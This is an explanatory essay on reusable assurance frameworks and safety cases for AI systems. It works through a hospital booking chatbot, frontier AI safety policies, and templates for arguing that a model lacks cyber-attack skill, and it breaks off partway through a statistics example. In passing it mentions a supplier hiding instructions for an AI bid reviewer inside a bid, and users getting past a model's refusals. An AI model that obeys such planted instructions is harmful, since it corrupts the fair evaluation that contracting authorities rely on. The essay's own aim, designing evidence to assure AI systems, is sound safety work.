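# Open and reusable assurance frameworks for AI systems: how they are used and what they trade off

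## What an assurance framework contains, and what makes it open or reusable

Assurance means giving people justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that an AI system meets stated safety or trust requirements. The people who need that confidence mostly did not build the system. They are relying parties, meaning buyers, regulators, insurers or members of the public who act on the developer's claims. A developer can produce assurance for a single product from scratch, but an assurance framework provides a shared, general structure that the same developer or a different one can reuse for another system.

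The running example is a hospital that wants to add an appointment assistant to its website, a chatbot that lets patients book, move and cancel outpatient visits. The hospital worries less about double bookings than about a patient who types that he has chest pain and would like to see someone next Thursday. The assistant should then stop booking and pass the conversation to a nurse. The vendor says that it does, and the hospital has to decide whether to believe this claim.

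### The safety case and its parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security or availability. The definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, ties the case to "a defined application in a defined environment". So a sound case for using the assistant in an adult outpatient service does not cover its use in a children's emergency department.

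Every such case has claims, arguments and evidence. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, by the safety firm Adelard, describes a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. "Patients who report urgent symptoms reach a nurse within a minute" qualifies, but "The assistant is safe" hardly does until someone adds what it is safe for. The evidence is the facts the vendor can point to, perhaps a report on 500 scripted test conversations and a log from the nurses' desk.

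The argument is the reasoning that connects those facts to the claim. Newcomers tend to skip it because a good test result seems sufficient. Here the vendor would have to argue that the scripted conversations resemble what patients write, that the hospital will run the tested version, and that a nurse will be at the desk to respond. If all 500 scripts are in well-written English, a perfect score only weakly supports a claim about patients who misspell words or write in Polish.

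Two widely used notations for drawing such arguments are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed at Adelard. They use different terms and shapes but follow the same three steps.

| Step | GSN | CAE | Appointment assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author wants to show | Goal (a rectangle) | Claim | Patients who report urgent symptoms reach a nurse within a minute |
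| Why the support is enough | Strategy (a parallelogram) | Argument | Treat recognising the symptoms and answering the handover as separate problems, and show that each works |
| The facts underneath | Solution (a circle) | Evidence | The test report; the log of the nurses' desk |

In GSN, the strategy leads to two smaller goals ("the assistant recognises urgent symptoms in patients' messages" and "a nurse answers every handover within a minute"), and each solution supports one of them. A large case keeps splitting goals until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. SCSC forbids loops, so no goal can support itself. Both notations let the author leave out the middle step. Adelard allows this where the reasoning is straightforward or the intended readers already understand it, but often considers it good practice to spell the reasoning out.

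The larger difference is in how GSN and CAE handle background. GSN has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, whereas a CAE author can write the context into the claim itself. Both notations let a reader find the step she doubts and ask about it, but neither makes the argument any better. SCSC says that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

### Where safety cases came from

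Safety cases grew out of the British regulation of dangerous industrial sites. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, describes how the regulation developed. In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens concluded that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso disaster in Italy followed two years later. From 1984, British rules required manufacturers at major-hazard sites to write a safety report. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The regulations that introduced them offshore carried out some of the main recommendations of the public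 inquiry into the disaster, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

Safety cases were in use before the explicit, structured argument was developed. Habli and colleagues write that Kelly and McDermid at York and Bishop and Bloomfield at Adelard laid the conceptual basis for such arguments in the 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic.

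### Criteria and conformity assessment

Most assurance frameworks still contain an older way of regulating safety. Wilkinson contrasts two British factory rules. One sets a goal, "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and leaves the employer to work out which parts are dangerous and how to fence them. The other forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance with the second rule with very little judgement.

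The power-press rule is close to what assurance practitioners call a criterion, which is a requirement stated precisely enough for an assessor to judge whether a system meets it. An assessor is anyone who checks the claim, inside or outside the developer. For the appointment assistant, a criterion might read "in an agreed set of urgent-symptom conversations, the assistant hands over at least 99 in 100". Conformity assessment means checking a system or an organisation against published criteria. *Conformity Assessment*, from the American standards institute NIST, reproduces the international definition in the standard ISO/IEC 17000, "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", with a note that the process can also end in a negative finding. BSI, NIST's British counterpart, says that a first, second or third party may do the checking, which in the example would be the vendor,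 the hospital and an outside laboratory.

A conformity certificate shows that the assistant met the criteria, but not whether meeting them is enough to make it safe in this hospital. The people who wrote the criteria presumably had a view on that, but they may never have written it down. In a safety case, the developer has to write out that reasoning, and somebody competent must then read and judge it, which is slower than ticking off a list. Many frameworks combine the two, using the certificate as evidence in the safety case. A certificate is also not a warranty. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the ISO/IEC 17000 wording that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not, of itself, provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

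### Five layers

An assurance framework can be divided into five layers, and its owner can release each one on different terms. People who talk about "publishing a framework" often mean only one of these layers.

| Layer | What it holds | Appointment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Outlines and fragments of safety cases | An outline for "urgent cases reach a nurse", with blanks for the hospital's details |
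| Criteria | Requirements that an assessor can judge | The 99-in-100 threshold |
| Test tools | Software that runs the tests and scores the answers | A program that plays the patient and records each handover |
| Test items | The questions or tasks themselves | The scripted conversations |
| Results | What the system scored, and the rules for reporting it | The score, the version tested, the date, the failures |

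The argument layer holds templates and patterns, terms that writers in this field use inconsistently. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the more useful distinction in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a study led from the Australian science agency CSIRO. A template is a blueprint for a complete safety case, with blanks to fill in for a particular system. A pattern is a smaller piece of argument that addresses one recurring problem, such as how to argue that a system is no riskier than the one it replaces when nobody certified the old one. SCSC uses "template" more narrowly, for an argument that repeats many times with only the data changing, as when the same reasoning covers 200 requirements, each with its own test.

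### Four meanings of "open"

When a framework's owner calls it open, they may mean that anyone can read it for free, that its licence lets others copy and change it, that outsiders can take part in drafting it, or that it works without any one company's product. A framework can be open in one of these senses without being open in the others.

The GSN standard is open in all four ways. Anyone can download it free, and its Creative Commons licence lets users share and adapt the text for any purpose if they credit the source and indicate any changes. Users of the notation from universities and industry drafted the first version by consensus between 2007 and 2011. Contributors to date include BAE Systems, Thales and the UK Ministry of Defence, and SCSC still invites comments. More than one program can draw the diagrams, including Adelard's tool, which supports GSN alongside CAE, and an unrelated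 one called gsn2x, which supports the core notation in full. However, support for the rest of the standard can be incomplete. According to gsn2x's *Standard support*, there are no plans to cover the extension for argument patterns, the part of GSN that matters most to someone who wants to reuse an argument.

Other documents are only partly open. ISO holds the copyright in ISO/IEC 17000 and sells the full text, and NIST needed permission to reprint a single definition from it. But any assessor can apply its vocabulary without buying software. CAE began inside one firm rather than through open drafting, but Adelard explains it for free on its website, and Lee and colleagues built their templates on it. The paper by Habli and colleagues is free to download from a university repository, but the repository's terms allow private study and reserve most other rights, so a vendor can read the paper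 but is not free to adapt it.

These meanings apply to each layer separately. A group of hospitals might publish its safety case outline and criteria under a free licence and release the test program as open-source software, but keep the scripted conversations private. A vendor who had the conversations could train the assistant on them, and a high score would then show little about how it behaves with real patients. Test questions withheld for this reason are called held-out items. Calling the hospitals' framework simply "open" or "closed" would leave out most of what a user needs to know.

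An open licence also leaves users responsible for how they apply a framework. SCSC tells users of its standard to rely on their own skill and judgement, and accepts no liability for how they use it.

Whether a framework is open does not depend on whether the model is open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the weights and run the model themselves. The hospital's assistant could run on a closed commercial model and still go through a fully public framework, or run on open weights while the vendor keeps every test private. Open weights let an assessor test a copy without the developer's cooperation, but they also let a vendor alter the model, and then evidence about the original may no longer apply.

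### What reuse requires

To reuse the first hospital's safety case for the appointment assistant, a second hospital needs permission to copy it and also needs to know what it was meant to cover. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says that a case should include the boundary of the system, the assumptions about how people will use and manage it, and the limits within which the case is valid. For patterns, it says the author should also set out when the pattern applies and what work remains after someone has applied it. Listing the remaining work is important because a borrowed argument can look finished even when its hardest step hasn't been filled in.

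The second hospital must also be able to replace the local details with its own. GSN marks the blanks, as in "a nurse at {service} answers every handover within {time}". A pattern can also offer alternatives, such as any one of three supporting goals, and optional branches. Before delivering the finished case, the author has to fill or remove every blank, except in the repetitive arguments described above, where a table of data can fill them. Large arguments can also be split into modules, so that the hospital can replace the part about staffing and keep the part about symptom recognition. But an author who cites a goal from another module asserts that the goal's context is consistent with the context and assumptions of her own argument, and she has to check that it is.

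Assumptions are likely to cause most of the trouble. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, and it applies to the whole argument beneath it. Suppose the first hospital has a nurse at the desk day and night, while the second closes its desk at six. The test report is still accurate and the assistant still recognises chest pain, but at nine in the evening the handover goes to an empty room. The second hospital will see the problem on a first reading if the first recorded "a nurse is on duty at all hours" as an assumption. If the assumption was left unstated, the second hospital may not discover the problem until it affects a patient.

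For AI systems, the recorded assumptions should also include that the model in use is the version that was tested, along with a way to detect when this is no longer true. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the owner cannot count on freezing the configuration that the assessor examined.

Reusability and openness are therefore separate properties. A vendor can reuse a private template at twenty hospitals, while a freely licensed safety case can depend so heavily on one hospital's routines that nobody else could adapt it. Even in the older safety industries, it is hard to tell how much reuse happens between organisations. Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse of argument patterns, particularly across organisational boundaries, and attributed this mainly to how few people publish their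 experience. The patterns may transfer poorly, or engineers may routinely reuse them without writing about it.

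## Deciding whether to share a framework: costs, comparability and incentives

Suppose ten vendors sell appointment assistants and thirty hospitals want to buy one. Each hospital could agree with each vendor on what evidence it will accept, or the whole group could write one framework and use it for every sale. People who favour the shared framework usually claim that it cuts duplicated work, makes results comparable, lets small developers and assessors into the market, and stops companies competing over the safety method. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Other industries have measured the saving in work, but the claim about competition is mostly assertion.

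### A cost example

The figures here are illustrative. If every pair of vendor and hospital spends 20 person-days settling assurance, the 300 pairs spend 6,000 in total. Suppose instead that a shared framework takes 1,000 person-days to write, each vendor spends 100 putting its evidence into the common form, and each hospital spends 10 learning to read it. The total is then 2,300, a saving of 3,700.

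With ten vendors, each extra hospital adds 200 person-days if it deals with them one by one, but only 10 if it uses the framework. The framework takes less work in total once there are at least eleven hospitals (2,110 person-days against 2,200 for eleven). In a small market, a framework wastes effort. Two vendors and five hospitals would need 1,250 person-days with one, but only 200 if each hospital dealt with each vendor separately.

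This version flatters the framework, because it assumes that a hospital can act on the shared evidence with no further work. The hospital that closes its nurses' desk at six could not do that. Somebody has to check the local assumptions for each pair, and somebody has to keep the framework current. If *a* is the adaptation work per pair and *u* is the upkeep, both in person-days, then:

saving = 3,700 − 300*a* − *u*

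| Adaptation per pair | Upkeep | Total with the framework | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,300 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 700 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 700 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 12 | 700 | 6,600 | −600 |

So a framework that halves the work for every pair, from 20 days to 10, can still save no time overall. A larger market would help in that case, but if adaptation takes 19 days per pair and there are ten vendors, sharing never saves time, however many hospitals join. Sharing is more worthwhile if the pairs would otherwise start again whenever a vendor changes its model, because the group can then spread the 1,000 days of writing over several rounds.

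### Evidence from garment factories and cloud services

Clothing factories have a similar problem, because a factory that supplies several brands may face a separate audit of its working conditions for each. In 2019 the Social & Labor Convergence Program (SLCP), an alliance that includes brands and manufacturers, launched a common assessment that brands can accept in place of their own. Most suppliers whose buyers accept it save at least $5,000 a year per buyer, according to *Converged Assessment Framework (CAF) Most Promising in Reducing Duplicative Social Auditing*, an article in the textile trade publication texfash.

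Audits have fallen less than this might suggest. The International Trade Centre's *Navigating the Regulatory Landscape* (2024) reports that audits fell at 33% of the facilities using the common assessment and rose at 12%, so the number presumably stayed the same at most of them. The study's national averages, reported in The Financial Express' *Apparel industry tops social audit even amid a global decline*, show that audits per facility fell between 2021 and 2023 from 3.2 to 2.6 in Vietnam and from 3.1 to 2.8 in China, but were 3.6 in both years in Bangladesh. The common assessment removes an audit only when a brand stops asking for its own. SLCP staff co-wrote the study, and a fall over time could have other causes.

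SLCP estimated that more than 7,250 facilities saved $23 million in 2022, or about $3,200 each, according to texfash's *Facilities Saved $23 million in Duplicative Audits Costs*. Its 2018 research had suggested that the assessment could free up $200 million by 2023, according to the trade publication Just Style. Reaching that figure would have required the saving to grow almost ninefold in a year. In 2022, 91% of the assessments found at least one breach of the law. SLCP hopes that factories will spend what they save on better conditions, but the saving measures only the reduction in the cost of checking.

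The US government's FedRAMP scheme standardises security assessments of cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat them. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 24 large agencies increased their authorisations by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. The increase is good evidence that agencies use the scheme, but not that it saves them money. Cost estimates for an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*, and the GAO recommended guidance to make agencies track costs consistently. In a later GAO review, 15 agencies still had difficulty obtaining authorised cloud services.

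FedRAMP also gives an example of a transition cost that the formula above would hide inside *u*. In a letter criticising the administration, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that officials had closed one route to authorisation before its replacement was ready, leaving companies that had already spent time and money on the old route in limbo. A vendor in that position may have to pay its joining cost twice.

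### What AI developers already have in common

The case for comparability is easiest to examine in frontier safety policies, in which AI developers set out how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three of these policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition covers twelve.

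| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

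Six of the companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements. These developers already share an outline that nobody imposed, but what they have written under each heading is difficult to compare.

OpenAI and Microsoft both use the rating High for models that could help someone create biological weapons, but they define it differently. OpenAI rates a model as High if it gives meaningful help to "novices" in creating a known threat, and it counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Microsoft rates a model as High if it meaningfully helps a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education, and as Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A model that helps someone with a year of college biology is High for OpenAI but could be High or Critical for Microsoft.

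The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. As public tools improve, the same model could fall below Amazon's threshold while staying above OpenAI's. xAI instead requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. That rate depends on how often the model refuses, so it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

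Companies also differ in how often they repeat tests. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, since replaced, required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

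New rules have so far standardised the topics that frameworks cover more than the thresholds they set. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain their thresholds, but each developer chooses its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks that signatories must consider, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but has each signatory define its own risk tiers.

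According to the business magazine Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American government institutes that test their models. A UK government study of the assurance market lists differing frameworks and terminology among the obstacles to interoperability.

All this is good evidence that results are hard to compare now, but weaker evidence that a shared framework would fix the problem, because only some of the differences are about vocabulary. Drafters could quickly agree on what "critical" means. But they would still disagree about whether to measure a model against the tools of 2021 or those of today, and a common template would not resolve this because the disagreement is about which risks matter.

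### Small firms, and competition over the method

In principle, a small developer gains from a shared framework because it can copy work it could not afford to commission, and a new assessor can use free test software such as Inspect. But joining takes a fixed amount of work, which is 100 person-days for the vendor in the example above. Even if joining saved the full 20 days for each customer, the vendor would save time overall only from the sixth customer onward, so a start-up with three hospital customers would do better to negotiate with each. The International Trade Centre found a similar delay in the garment industry, where small and medium-sized firms took two to three years to save on audit costs.

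Certification can make entry harder still. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a British policy paper, warns that certifying assurance processes can take so long and cost so much that smaller firms go without. It cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, another British government team, recommends accreditation requirements for assessors that newcomers can meet but that still protect quality. That is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how strict those requirements should be for AI.

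The argument against competing on the safety method is that a company should not win customers by inventing an easier way to pass. *Audit Fatigue*, an Asian Dialogues paper on the garment trade, urges brands to stop using social audits to compete with each other, but it does not measure what happens when they stop. Google DeepMind's policy offers a more concrete reason to coordinate. For models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, the company recommends a very high level of security for the weights, but adds that the frontier AI field as a whole must take this on. If only one developer paid for such security, its rivals' weights would remain easier to steal.

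This claim is in tension with the one about new assessors entering the market. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wants new assessors partly because they could bring more effective techniques, which means letting them compete on method. The two claims are compatible if companies agree on what counts as passing and assessors compete to find better ways of checking it.

### The case against sharing

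The most basic difficulty is free-riding, as the cost example shows. The framework saves the group 3,700 person-days, but no vendor would write it alone, because writing and then using it would take 1,100 person-days, while dealing with thirty hospitals separately takes at most 600. If the ten vendors split the writing equally, each spends 200 person-days in total and all of them gain, but each would gain more by leaving the writing to the other nine.

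There is little direct evidence of how often free-riding stops a framework from appearing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology judges that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak, and has set aside £11 million for a fund to support these methods. Besides public funding, an industry body that charges its members can also address free-riding. Some free-riding is harmless. G42's policy allows the company to presume that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already placed below that threshold. G42 benefits from tests that somebody else paid for, but repeating those tests would add little if they were sound, and the original tester loses only if it had hoped to charge for the result.

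An assessor may fund years of research into a better test by selling exclusive use of it. If a shared framework required the firm to give the test away, it might not develop another. This is a serious argument, though it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data about the number of firms affected or the investment lost. The usual reply is that firms can charge for assessments instead of for the method. BSI already sells a service that audits algorithms and datasets against published technical standards, and Adelard gives away its explanation of CAE. An owner can also share its criteria while keeping its test tools private. The reply is more convincing for firms whose skill lies in doing assessments than for those whose only product is a single test.

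Sharing a framework may also pull developers towards the least demanding requirement. If an agreement needs every developer's signature, the most reluctant one effectively sets the threshold. Existing policies already create mild pressure of this kind. For example, under its policy, Google DeepMind may treat its security for a model as adequate if it matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. If every developer had that clause, each could justify its own security by pointing to the others.

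But a common minimum can also raise standards for companies that fall below it. Three of the twelve policies in the METR comparison have no capability thresholds, and five do not commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, so a minimum that required both would demand more of those companies than they now promise. A minimum is more likely to lower standards if buyers and regulators treat it as sufficient, or if large firms control the drafting. A hospital can partly protect itself by adding its own stricter terms, although each addition increases the work of adapting the framework.

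The hardest objection to answer today seems to be that the field may be agreeing too early. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology writes that certifying assurance processes now "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist", and that certification would make it harder for firms to update their methods as practice improves. It also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If a shared framework were built on such a metric, everyone who used it would repeat the error.

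The best response is to share only the parts of a framework that people already agree on. The METR comparison suggests that developers could adopt common headings, definitions and reporting formats now, while each developer states and defends its own thresholds. They would then revise the framework as evidence accumulates, much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to reviewing their own policies at least once a year.

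Revisions reduce the saving, however. Suppose that each new version of the hospitals' framework takes its drafters 300 person-days and each of the ten vendors 25. If each pair needs five days of adaptation and there is no other upkeep, the fourth revision would use up the last of the saving.

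## Building a safety case from a reusable template

Suppose a safety engineer at the hospital must write the case for the appointment assistant. She describes the system and its setting, chooses a published template, fills in the top claim and breaks it into smaller claims. Then she attaches evidence, records her assumptions and decides what would make her revise the case. She will probably repeat some of these steps, because she may have to narrow the claim or ask the vendor for changes after a poor test result.

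### Filling in the blanks

The description has to cover more than the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, the documents and software connected to it, and how people work with it. Two hospitals that give the same model different instructions therefore have different systems to assess. The engineer lists the model version, the vendor's standing instructions, the assistant's access to the booking calendar, the software that alerts the nurses, and the opening hours of their desk.

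Which template she needs depends on why she thinks the system is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments from inability (the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards), from control (the safeguards prevent it) and from trustworthiness (the model could do it but consistently behaves well). The chatbot could offer a man with chest pain an appointment next week, so she can't argue from inability. The hospital hasn't agreed on how many missed emergencies it would tolerate, so she picks a template that compares the chatbot with the hospital's existing telephone switchboard.

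Her top claim might read: "For adult outpatients who write in English while the nurses' desk is open, version 4 of the assistant passes on urgent cases at least as reliably as the switchboard." Each condition excludes patients or times of day for which the hospital has no evidence. If the vendor later tests the assistant in Polish, she can widen the claim.

The engineer can break the claim down with two moves that Goemans and colleagues use throughout their template. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as recognising urgent symptoms and answering the alert. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to test, here the 500 scripted conversations instead of real patients' messages. Each move needs a side-claim to justify it, either that the parts are complete or that the substitute is close enough. Her side-claim that the parts are complete is false,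 because an alert can also get lost between the assistant and the desk, so she adds a third part, that the software delivers every alert.

When the engineer attaches evidence, she notes who produced it, when, on which version, and which patients it covers. Then she records her assumptions and any defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. For example, patients may describe a heart attack as indigestion, and the scripts might not include this. Some assumptions need no support, such as Goemans and colleagues' assumption that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel. But the assumption that a nurse is at the desk does need support, so the engineer should attach the staff rota.

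The last step is to list the events that require reopening the case, such as a new model version, changed instructions, shorter desk hours, or more than one late answer in a month. For each event, she names the part of the argument to redo and the person responsible. If the model version changes, the symptom tests must be repeated, but she can keep the staffing evidence. Goemans and colleagues put such rules in a revision protocol and add an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly. The hospital's emergency protocol could be as simple as a switch that sends every patient back to the telephone line.

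### The CSIRO-led framework

Lee and colleagues built their framework from a review of 112 studies collected in August 2025. Most of the safety cases made conditional claims and supported them with tests, but they often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without setting a numerical limit or saying whether anyone had assured the baseline. Many did not specify how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. The framework therefore requires authors to state comparators and thresholds, quality criteria for evidence, and triggers for revalidation.

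It sorts claims into three types. An assertion-based claim is either absolute ("the assistant is acceptably safe for booking") or marginal ("it is at least as safe as the switchboard"). A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as one language or one group of users. One version adds a fallback, so the system halts or hands over to a person when it detects it has left those limits.

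A capability-limited claim is that a system is safe because of something it cannot or will not do. The limit may come from outside the model, as when the assistant has no access to medical records, or from the model's own trained behaviour. Lee and colleagues count a refusal as intrinsic only if it comes from the model, and as a control if a filter around the model produces it. An author who mistakes the filter's refusals for the model's own may keep relying on them after someone has removed the filter.

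The paper's abstract lists five types of argument, while the body has six, the addition being the capability-oriented type.

| Argument type | For the appointment assistant | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | If the assistant misses a symptom, a separate filter catches it | The two layers do not fail on the same messages |
| Comparative | It misses no more urgent cases than the switchboard | The comparison is fair, and the switchboard is good enough |
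| Risk-based | The estimated miss rate is below the hospital's limit | The estimate is sound and someone has justified the limit |
| Causal or explanatory | It missed symptoms because the software cut off long messages, and the vendor has fixed that | The diagnosis is correct |
| Capability-oriented | It cannot cancel a visit until the patient confirms | The restriction works however patients phrase their requests |
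| Normative | The vendor follows a recognised safety standard | Following the standard is enough for this use |

These types overlap. For example, an argument from compliance with a guideline appears under both the risk-based and the normative headings. Lee and colleagues intend this, because they see the types as ways of looking at an argument, not as exclusive categories. This helps an author notice what an argument depends on, but it is less useful for comparing cases from different organisations, since two authors can label the same reasoning differently. Lee and colleagues found a similar fault, inconsistent terminology, in earlier classifications.

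The framework also pairs each argument with a form of reasoning, but some of the worked examples are weaker than the scheme they illustrate. In one, a new language model matches or beats widely used ones on safety benchmarks, and the author concludes that it is safe. The scores support only the claim that it is no worse on those benchmarks, because nobody in the example has shown that the other models are safe for the purpose in question.

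Evidence falls into seven types: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a given property), operational records, and mechanistic evidence about how the model works internally. The hospital could produce or commission most of these, but if the assistant runs on a closed commercial model, the developer would have to provide the mechanistic evidence.

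### Four patterns for recurring problems

Lee and colleagues combine these pieces into four patterns, each for a problem that traditional engineering cases seldom faced in this form. The discovery-driven pattern is for systems whose hazards nobody can list in advance. The safety case's author limits where the system may operate, tests it under stress and attack, explains and fixes each hazard found, and then shows that the remaining failure rate is below a set limit. The search for hazards becomes part of the evidence, although it can't prove that the testers found every important hazard.

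The marginal-risk pattern is for tasks with no agreed right answer. The author chooses a comparator and measures both systems in three ways. Predictability tests check whether answers stay the same when someone rephrases the question. Capability tests measure performance on safety-relevant tasks. In games, people or other AI systems try to expose hidden failures. The author then has to show, at a stated level of confidence, that Δ ≤ δ, where Δ is how much worse the new system performs and δ is the largest difference she will accept.

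For systems that keep changing, the continuous-evolution pattern combines a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version and live measurements called safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and has an acceptable range. For example, the hospital might track how many alerts wait longer than a minute. A careful author would also compare each update with the version the hospital first approved, because if each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten acceptable updates could make the assistant ten points worse.

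The threshold-comparator pattern helps when a system has to satisfy several numerical limits that may conflict. The hospital might limit both missed emergencies and false alarms. Making the assistant more cautious would reduce missed emergencies but send the nurses more false alarms. The author has to state in advance how she will combine the limits and which takes priority, so that she can't choose the rule after seeing the results.

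A safety case can combine the patterns. In Lee and colleagues' example, the case for a conversational agent combines discovery-driven testing, a comparison with a human helpdesk and a procedure for updates. The hospital's case would look much the same.

### What the tender study tested

Lee and colleagues applied the marginal-risk pattern to a government pilot for evaluating tenders, the bids that suppliers submit for public contracts. Normally two people score each bid independently and settle differences by discussion or by consulting a third person. The pilot replaced one of the two with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which scored bids using the scoring criteria. The team did not train it on past scores, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

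The top claim was that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Marginal risk is the difference between the two:

marginal risk = risk(AI + human) − risk(human + human)

Human pairs and AI-human pairs both assessed 200 synthetic tenders. The average inconsistency rate was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the AI-human pairs, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues report that the result stayed within an acceptance threshold of 5% at 95% confidence.

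What that threshold applies to is unclear, because the paper uses Δ for both the difference of −0.2 points and the AI-human rate of 2.8%. If 5% is a cap on the rate, the test does not use the human pairs. If it is a margin on the difference, the AI-human pairs could have been inconsistent 8% of the time, more than two and a half times the human rate, and still have counted as no worse.

The study shows that a team that knows the framework can turn one pattern into a readable safety case. It defines risk along nine dimensions, including security, fairness and privacy, but gives figures only for inconsistency, and two reviewers who agree can both be wrong. It also doesn't report results from the pattern's adversarial games, which might have covered a supplier who hides instructions to the AI reviewer inside a bid.

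Lee and colleagues did not try the other three patterns, use live tenders, or have an outside team fill in the template. They also did not measure whether the template saved any work, which a group would want to know before deciding whether to share one. They conclude that organisations can safely adopt the AI reviewer, but a difference of 0.2 points on synthetic cases is far too little evidence for that.

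### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous skill

The template by Goemans and colleagues is narrower than the CSIRO-led framework and gives more detail on each step. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. A developer would use it to argue that a general-purpose model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't skilled enough to help attackers significantly.

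The developer starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model counts as giving uplift if it raises this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This inference may be less reliable for AI than for people, because an AI model can fail at something people find easy and succeed at something harder.

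Developers use each risk model to design proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of text. These are easy to mark because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the AI model's help. Experiments are the best way to find out, though volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

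The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model's help, which measures directly how much they gain but is expensive. In an automated evaluation, the model works through the tasks as an agent, alone or with some human guidance. Both may be necessary, because an attacker with some technical skill could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

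Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on monitoring after release and on the revision and emergency protocols to deal with them. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: harm may spread faster than the people monitoring the model can respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. Developers cannot effectively withdraw open-weight models because other people already have copies, so a safety case for releasing one has to consider risks further into the future.

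Goemans and colleagues describe the template as a proof of concept. The AI Security Institute adds that a full safety case would also need sociotechnical arguments, for instance that the developer has a sound safety culture and well-trained staff. The template suits a small or deliberately limited model. Its argument no longer holds once a model acquires the skill in question.

### A worked branch: 60 runs without a success

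The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer uses a proxy task in which its small model must find a weakness planted in a test program, and wants to show that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time. The evaluator decides in advance to make 60 independent runs, and the model fails every one.

That doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The evaluator looks for the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

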